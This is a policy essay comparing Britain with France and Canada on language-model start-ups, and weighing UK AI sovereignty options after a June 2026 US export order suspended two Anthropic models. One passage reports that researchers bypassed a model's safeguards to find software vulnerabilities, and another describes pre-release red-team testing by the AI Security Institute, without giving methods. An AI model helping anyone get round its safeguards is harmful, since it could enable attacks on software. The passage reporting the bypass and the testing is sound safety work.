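Other former DeepMind staff started language-model companies in America. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded Inflection AI in California in 2022, and it raised $1.3 billion the following year. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of his staff. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo in London, co-founded Reflection AI, a New York company that raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight frontier models. People trained at DeepMind were therefore willing to compete in language models, and investors were willing to fund them, but it was difficult to get them to do it in London.

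Timing probably matters too. AMI Labs, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun founded in Paris after leaving Meta, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 for world models. LeCun has long doubted language models, so his choice may have had little to do with competition. Still, the largest new laboratories in both cities chose methods other than language models in 2026, which suggests that London's recent start-ups do little to explain why the city had no language-model champion in 2023.

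### How Mistral began

Mistral is a better guide to those years. Arthur Mensch, who had worked at DeepMind's Paris office, founded it in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta's Paris laboratory. Mensch had co-written the Chinchilla paper on how to divide compute between model size and training data. Lample and Lacroix had helped create Llama, which Meta had released two months earlier.

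Much of the expertise in Paris, as in London, thus came from foreign companies. The careers of the Chinchilla paper's first three authors show how small the difference between the two cities was. Jordan Hoffmann joined Inflection and later led Microsoft's AI laboratory in London. Sebastian Borgeaud stayed with Google and has now moved to California. Mensch started Mistral in Paris. If Hoffmann or Borgeaud had founded a company in London in 2023, the history of British AI might look quite different.

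Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, five months after its founding. The model had about 7 billion parameters and beat a version of Llama 2 almost twice its size on all the benchmarks the company reported. Anyone could download it and use it commercially. In December the company announced a €385 million funding round and released Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on most reported benchmarks.

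### Testing the explanations

Early funding cannot explain why Mistral arose in Paris, because the same foreign investors were willing to back a London team they believed in. Mistral's €105 million seed round in June 2023 was about the same size as the one Stability AI had raised eight months before. Lightspeed, which had co-led Stability AI's round, led Mistral's too, and two London venture firms, LocalGlobe and Firstminute Capital, also invested. The American firms Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst led Mistral's next two large rounds. No European company led a large round until September 2025, when the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML supplied €1.3 billion of €1.7 billion.

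The release strategy explains a good deal, but it was not enough by itself. Free downloads let an unknown company reach thousands of developers without a sales force, and let outsiders confirm that its models were good. Stability AI had done the same with Stable Diffusion, a far more popular product. Mistral differed by then keeping some of its stronger models closed, selling access to them through Microsoft's cloud from February 2024, and offering businesses help running models on their own machines.

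Mistral trained its first model on chips from CoreWeave, an American cloud company, and on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, so cheap French electricity played almost no part at the beginning. Leonardo had nearly 14,000 chips, while Britain's largest public GPU systems in 2023 had a few hundred each. Britain joined the European supercomputing partnership behind Leonardo only in 2024. Limited access to public supercomputers put London founders at a disadvantage, although a founder with €105 million could also have rented chips from CoreWeave.

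State backing mattered more as Mistral grew than when it started. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, took part in the seed round but did not lead it. Cédric O, a former digital minister, was an early adviser and shareholder, and lobbied for lighter European rules on foundation models. President Macron urged people to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT, and the armed forces ministry later signed an agreement to use its models. Meanwhile, British ministers were turning their foundation model taskforce into a safety institute. Ministerial praise would not have helped a company with a bad model, but it probably helped Mistral win customers who wanted an alternative to American suppliers.

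Those customers are the clearest difference between Mistral and Cosine today. The shipping group CMA CGM, whose chairman had invested in the seed round, agreed in 2025 to spend €100 million with Mistral over five years. BNP Paribas, Stellantis and Orange also became customers or partners. Britain has banks and industrial companies of similar size, but so far they have signed only memoranda with Cosine. Seena Rejal, who works for the London AI company NetMind, argues that America beats Britain on sales, not talent (Rejal, in *Where is the UK's Mistral?*). The comparison with France partly supports him, but Mistral won its largest contracts only after it had models to sell, so customers explain its growth better than its origin.

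The remaining explanations are the team and the timing. Mistral's three founders, who had just worked on leading language models, left their employers together in the spring of 2023, when about €100 million was still enough to compete with other open-weight developers. In London, the largest group with similar experience was at DeepMind, which Google merged with Google Brain that spring and put to work on Gemini. Researchers who stayed there had enormous compute and could start building a frontier model immediately.

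Employment law may have made it harder to leave an employer in London. French courts generally refuse to enforce a non-compete clause unless the employer pays the employee for it, whereas English law has no such rule. But the founders' contracts are not public, and DeepMind reportedly paid some of the people it held to these clauses. With only one successful company in Paris to go on, luck could also explain much of the difference.

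### Where Mistral stands

Mistral has become an established company, though not a frontier one. Mensch said in February 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $400 million. Anthropic earned that much in just over two days in the third quarter. In March Mistral borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips, so French electricity now matters to it in a way it did not in 2023.

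Mistral's models remain some way behind the leaders. In October 2026 the top six entries in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, an index of performance in fields such as finance and software, were all American or Chinese. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 68.9%, and Grok 4.7 was sixth with 55.0%. Vals AI also lists Mistral Large 4, but it was not among the top six. A British Mistral would have given the country a respected domestic supplier with its own general-purpose models, but one still well behind the American frontier.

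Mistral trained Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model it released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, has nearly twice as many chips, of roughly similar speed. Britain therefore already had a public machine large enough to train such a model, but hundreds of projects shared it, and no British company was ready to use all of it.

### A check against Toronto

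Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, is evidence that the team and the timing matter. Co-founder Aidan Gomez had worked on the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. He started the company more than three years before ChatGPT, when very few others were selling language models to businesses. The Canadian government's promise of up to C$240 million for compute came only in December 2024, so public money cannot explain how Cohere started.

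Canada differed from Britain in later-stage funding. PSP Investments, a Canadian public-sector pension investor, led Cohere's $500 million round in 2024. British ministers want pension funds to make this kind of investment. Cohere raised a further $500 million in 2025 at a valuation of $6.8 billion.

Cohere has also avoided competing directly with the largest laboratories. It sells search, translation and speech models as well as general language models, and lets customers run them privately. Its first open-source agentic coding model, *North Mini Code*, has 30 billion parameters and is aimed at "sovereign developers", much the same market as Cosine's. Cohere also drew on British talent, hiring Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor who had worked at DeepMind, as its chief scientist in 2022.

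## Whether Britain needs a frontier model of its own

Mistral, Cohere and Cosine all sell to customers who worry about depending on American AI. Those customers saw an example of the risk in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone, including people in Britain.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations looking for security flaws in software. On Friday 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including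 Anthropic's own employees. That presumably covered most of its London office.

Anthropic suspended both models for all customers because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, though the order did not require it to cut off Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

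The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but it also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

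On 26 June the government let some American organisations have Mythos 5 back. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, less than three weeks after it disappeared. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its partners outside the United States when the controls ended.

The practical harm in Britain was probably small, because people had been using Fable 5 for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. An order a year after the launch would have done much more damage, because by then companies would have built products on the model. The American government later also limited OpenAI's latest models to a small group of approved American organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*.

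### What people mean by AI sovereignty

*Tech sovereignty*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives the strictest definition of sovereignty, applying the term to infrastructure that one jurisdiction entirely operates, houses and governs. No country meets that standard for AI, and even the United States gets most of its advanced chips from Taiwan.

Other definitions are about having choices. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) describes a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about AI without being self-sufficient. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* prefers the term "AI agency", and adds that a country with some capacity of its own may deter others from cutting it off.

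How a government defines sovereignty affects what it buys. A minister who accepts the strict definition needs British models, data centres and eventually chips, while a minister who wants only a choice of suppliers might be satisfied with a second foreign one. The looser definitions do not specify how much choice is enough, so almost any project can qualify as sovereign. A better test is what a project would provide if a foreign supplier suddenly withdrew, or if foreign suppliers stayed but slowly raised their prices.

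### The warnings and the proposals

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026) on 7 July, while Fable 5's return was still news. The report warned that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for access to technology. Two days later, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told the Commons that the American order had proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

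The MPs mainly complained that the government had no clear plan. The Conservatives had sorted technologies into those Britain should own, those it should develop with partners and those it only needed access to. Labour's publications have not mentioned that framework, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). Keir Starmer had argued that a public list of priorities would reveal Britain's weaknesses to hostile states. The MPs replied that Russia and China probably already knew those weaknesses, and that secrecy mostly left British companies uninformed. They suggested giving any sensitive details to Parliament's intelligence committee in confidence.

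The committee asked ministers to define sovereignty, identify the dependencies that matter and spend accordingly, but it did not ask for a British frontier model. Its inquiry concentrated on health, quantum technology and space, so the report is better evidence of the government's lack of a plan than of what a national model would achieve.

Researchers at the Oxford Martin School, who briefed MPs in the same week, estimate that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI compute but has sovereign control over only about 0.1% (*Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). The 0.1% figure is believable because Isambard-AI's chips equal about 0.1% of those that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic alone were using at the end of 2025, and Britain has few other large AI machines under public control.

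The researchers are particularly concerned about the control plane, the software a cloud company uses to assign machines to customers and start their jobs. A foreign owner could make servers in Britain unusable by withdrawing it. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, is more positive about foreign-built data centres, which it says bring partial gains in sovereignty. Both views are reasonable. A British court can give orders to a company with a building in Essex, but a hospital that relies on the company's servers cannot wait for a ruling while they are off.

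The Oxford group wants the state to control enough compute for critical national functions. It also wants Britain to build advanced models with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, in a consortium like Airbus or the European physics laboratory CERN.

On 30 September executives from technology, defence and infrastructure companies asked the government for at least £20 billion over five years. The signatories include Cosine, which is developing Lumen Sovereign, and BT, PA Consulting, Kainos, HPE, Leonardo, Telefónica Tech and Sopra Steria (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). The package would combine public investment, purchase guarantees and co-investment, and would fund compute, power, data centres, networks and British-led models. They argue that countries without these depend on decisions made elsewhere.

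These companies would probably win much of the resulting work, and at least four of the eight have foreign parent companies. In *What does Sovereign AI mean in a UK context?*, Kainos, a Belfast software company, makes a more modest proposal. It accepts that Britain will not make its own AI chips for the foreseeable future and recommends "assured access" to compute instead.

George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, also said in October that Britain needs its own AI because foreign systems could be cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). In November the institute's security centre, CETaS, which also proposed the Strategic AI Capability label, called for a medium-sized open-weight model, to be first built in late 2027.

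The Tony Blair Institute disagrees about the goal. Its paper *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT*, published in March 2026, three months before the American order, argues that Britain cannot raise enough capital to lead at the frontier and can gain more by adapting open models. It proposes turning the government's in-house AI team, i.AI, into a national open-source laboratory with a small technical core and visiting fellows. The laboratory would adapt open models to fields such as health, prepare data, and maintain software that departments share.

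Ministers have declined to aim for self-sufficiency. Asked in February about a "Sovereign Frontier Lab", Kanishka Narayan said Britain should have access to the best global models and build its own capability where that matters most (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In July Liz Kendall told MPs that no country could control the whole chain from metals to models. She wanted Britain to have more "leverage", meaning strengths that other countries need, and named chips, the subject of the AI Hardware Plan, and new kinds of foundation model. But she warned that without enough data centres Britain would be "in hock to the US" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026).

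The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, also considers influence more important for Britain than self-sufficiency. In October it urged the government to produce a sovereignty plan, warning that Britain could otherwise become a "high-value AI customer" (Daws (2026), in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

| Option | After a sudden loss | Against a slow price rise | Useful from | Rough public cost |
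|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign open-weight models on British machines | Somewhat older capability | Limits prices for routine work | Now | Small, using existing machines |
| Open-source laboratory | Staff who can run and adapt the substitutes | Makes switching cheaper | About a year after funding | Perhaps £15 million a year |
| CETaS's medium-sized model | A British model and a team to improve it | Limits prices for routine work | Late 2027 | About $60–140 million in compute |
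| The £20 billion programme | Much more domestic compute | Helps if the state sells it at cost | Partly in the 2030s | £4 billion a year |
| Five-country consortium | Possibly a near-frontier model | Adds a competitor | Probably the 2030s | About £1.8 billion a year for Britain |
| Leverage | Perhaps an earlier return of access | Some bargaining power | Uncertain | Mostly existing programmes |

### If access stopped suddenly

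The cheapest protection against losing access to foreign models is to download the best open-weight ones in advance and prepare to run them in Britain. Nobody can recall such a model after its release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) lists this among the risks of open models, but it is their main attraction for this purpose.

Britain already has enough public chips for a basic AI service. In early 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that it served its models on an average of about 1,800 chips, which produced 168 billion output tokens in a day. Isambard-AI has three times as many chips of a similar kind. At the same rate it could produce about 500 billion tokens a day, or roughly 5,000 words for every person in Britain. Isambard-AI's access rules allow officials to pause other users' work.

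That would cover a lot of drafting, translation and search. It would cover much less of the work done by AI agents, because a programmer who runs several of them all day can use hundreds of times as many tokens as someone who asks a chatbot a few questions. Hospitals and banks would also have to connect the substitute to their systems and test it. They could do this within days if they had rehearsed it, but otherwise it would probably take months.

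Running a foreign model has other limits:

- The model gets older. If its developer stops publishing new versions, a good substitute in the first month may be a poor one two years later.
- Britain would still depend on foreign developers for the original. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* finds that, of 40 national model projects that disclose their method, 19 build on an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and four do both. American companies supply nearly two-thirds of the base models.
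- Users can remove an open model's safeguards by training it further, and *Beyond the Binary* finds large differences in how carefully developers test their models before release. A hidden fault in a foreign model could also be very hard to find.
- Some jobs need the best model available. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds software vulnerabilities better than any other model, so British defenders who lost it would be at a disadvantage against an attacker who still had something similar.

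A British frontier model would solve these problems only if the company also controlled its machines. Ineffable Intelligence rents its chips from Google, so an American order that covered cloud services could stop its work too. The American government might be able to restrict even a model trained in Britain. In January 2025 the Biden administration claimed control over some closed models trained abroad on American chips, under a rule that exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply, but another president could revive the idea.

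CETaS's proposal therefore has one clear advantage, because a published model is hard for any government to withdraw. Building one would not have to be expensive. The final training run for the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section would take about 4.4 million GPU hours, which is five weeks on Isambard-AI or about $13 million at $3 an hour. If that run took the same share of research compute as final runs did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the whole project would need roughly $60 million to $140 million of compute, plus salaries.

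Such a model would probably be worse than the best foreign open-weight models. Its value in an emergency depends on whether those models are still available and whether British users trust them. The better argument for building it is that the team would learn to make the next one. Lawfare, an American website on law and security, makes this case for Europe with a comparison to Japan, which has the materials and industry to build nuclear weapons quickly but has not done so. A country with similar capacity in AI could deploy open models soon after a cut-off, or train a "good enough" one itself. A modest national model could be a sensible way to give British engineers experience of large training runs.

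The £20 billion programme would provide much more capacity, but not soon. At the British costs used earlier for a 100-megawatt site, £20 billion would cover about 240,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the buildings to house them and five years of power. Those chips would provide about half the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. They would need more than 500 megawatts, and new sites can wait years for a grid connection. Spending all the money this way would leave nothing for developing models.

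A consortium of countries would share the cost. Anthropic spent about $6 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026, a rate of $12 billion a year. Split equally among five countries, that is about $2.4 billion (£1.8 billion) each a year, although Anthropic's bill has been growing fourfold annually. The five governments would also have to agree on where the machines go, who leads and who may use the model. The governments behind Airbus agreed to develop an airliner in 1967, but Britain withdrew in 1969 and the plane did not carry passengers until 1974. An AI laboratory could start faster by renting chips, but even half of that seven-year delay would leave it several generations of models behind.

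Leverage would have done little to help Britain in June. It works when a government threatens Britain specifically and has time to consider how Britain might respond. The June order covered all foreigners and came three days after the models launched, apparently because of one technical report. Good relations might shorten a future cut-off, but American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

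### If prices rose slowly

A slow price rise would be less dramatic than a cut-off but may be more likely, because the American laboratories still need to cover their costs. At the same sales volume, Anthropic would have needed prices only about 3% higher to break even in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI would have needed them about 160% higher in 2025.

A customer who can switch puts a limit on how far a supplier can raise its price. The highest annual price worth paying is

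P = R + S + Q

where R is the yearly cost of running the substitute, S the cost of switching, spread over several years, and Q the yearly value lost because the substitute is less capable. Suppose an NHS trust pays £1 million a year for a foreign model. If R is £800,000, S is £100,000 and Q is £200,000, the trust should leave when the price passes £1.1 million. If the foreign model improves and Q doubles, the supplier can charge £1.3 million.

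Open-weight models therefore protect customers well for routine work, where Q is small, but poorly for work that needs the best model. The Tony Blair Institute's laboratory would mainly reduce S, because departments could share tools that work with several models. This looks like good value, since a core team of 100 people costing £150,000 each would need £15 million a year, less than 0.1% of the public sector's £26 billion digital budget. CETaS's model would add one more substitute to the several that already exist. Public data centres could lower R if the state sold the compute at cost, but expensive British electricity would raise it.

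A British frontier company would not necessarily charge less than its rivals. Its investors would want a return, and its compute bill would be similar. It would add competition, and more of the profit might stay in Britain. But ministers who wanted low prices would have to subsidise the company, regulate it or make cheap access a condition of public investment.

Ordinary contracts can already do part of this job. A department can fix prices for several years, require the right to export its data and avoid software that works with only one model. A customer that can credibly switch suppliers has some bargaining power, even if it is the "high-value AI customer" that the Council warns against becoming.

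### Influence without a frontier developer

Britain's main source of influence over frontier AI is the AI Security Institute. Developers let its staff test models before release for dangerous abilities and ways round the safeguards. Anthropic names the institute among the groups that spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Developers get free work from specialists, and their safety claims become more credible. The British government learns what new models can do, sometimes before the public has heard of them. Since July the institute has come under Patrick Vallance's AI Taskforce, which reports directly to the prime minister (Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026)).

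This influence depends heavily on developers' goodwill. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to have their models tested before release, but Politico reported five months later that several had not yet allowed it. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies had evidently found the arrangement useful, which makes it more likely to last, but they could still withdraw.

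Because of the June order, the institute also needs Washington's permission. Its British staff are foreign nationals, and Anthropic's account does not mention an exemption for them. Britain had helped to test Fable 5 but still lost access to it. To settle the matter, Anthropic promised the American government earlier access to its models, prompt warnings about serious weaknesses and a large allocation of compute for testing. It announced no similar promises to Britain.

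Parliament could make testing compulsory for companies that sell advanced models in Britain. That would make testers less dependent on the companies, but Britain has only about 3% of the world economy, so a developer might delay its launch there. A British law also could not override an American export order. Britain would have more control over a frontier developer based and owned in London. That is a real argument for having one, but it would be an expensive way to get access for testers.

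The institute also covers only part of the problem. The Bennett School notes that hospitals, welfare offices and councils use hundreds of AI systems that public bodies can inspect only with the supplier's consent. Ministers could write inspection rights into the contracts for these systems without owning a model.

### The case for spending on adoption instead

Most of the economic benefit of AI is likely to come from using it, and a British hospital can use an American model. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* warns governments not to use sovereignty as an excuse to avoid the best systems. The institute has received large donations from Larry Ellison, a co-founder of the American cloud company Oracle, but its argument does not depend on who funds it.

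The £4 billion a year requested in the September letter is about 0.13% of Britain's annual output of about £3 trillion. Spending the same money on training, better data and new software would pay for itself if it raised output by slightly more than 0.13%, but it is uncertain whether it would. In the government's 2024 trial of Copilot, civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but a separate evaluation at the business department found no firm evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

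The two kinds of spending also affect each other, because a country that uses AI more would lose more if its access were cut off. Suppose AI eventually adds 1% to British output, or £30 billion a year. Each day without any AI would cost about £82 million. A £4 billion annual programme that prevented all such losses would pay for itself only if Britain would otherwise lose all its AI for about 49 days or more every year. If older or open-weight models preserved nine-tenths of the benefit, even a year-long cut-off would cost £3 billion, so the programme could not pay for itself as insurance.

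This estimate leaves out defence, where a week without a good model could matter more than any effect on output. It also leaves out the political pressure a foreign government could apply by threatening a cut-off, and it assumes substitutes would be ready. If they were not, a one-in-ten chance each year of losing all AI for twelve months would have an expected cost of £3 billion a year, close to the cost of the programme.

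Preparing to switch models costs much less than building a frontier model. A department that adopts Claude or Gemini can keep a tested open-weight substitute, run it for a few days each year and pay for guaranteed access to chips in an emergency. Even if this added 5% to a £10 million annual contract, the extra cost would be £500,000 a year.
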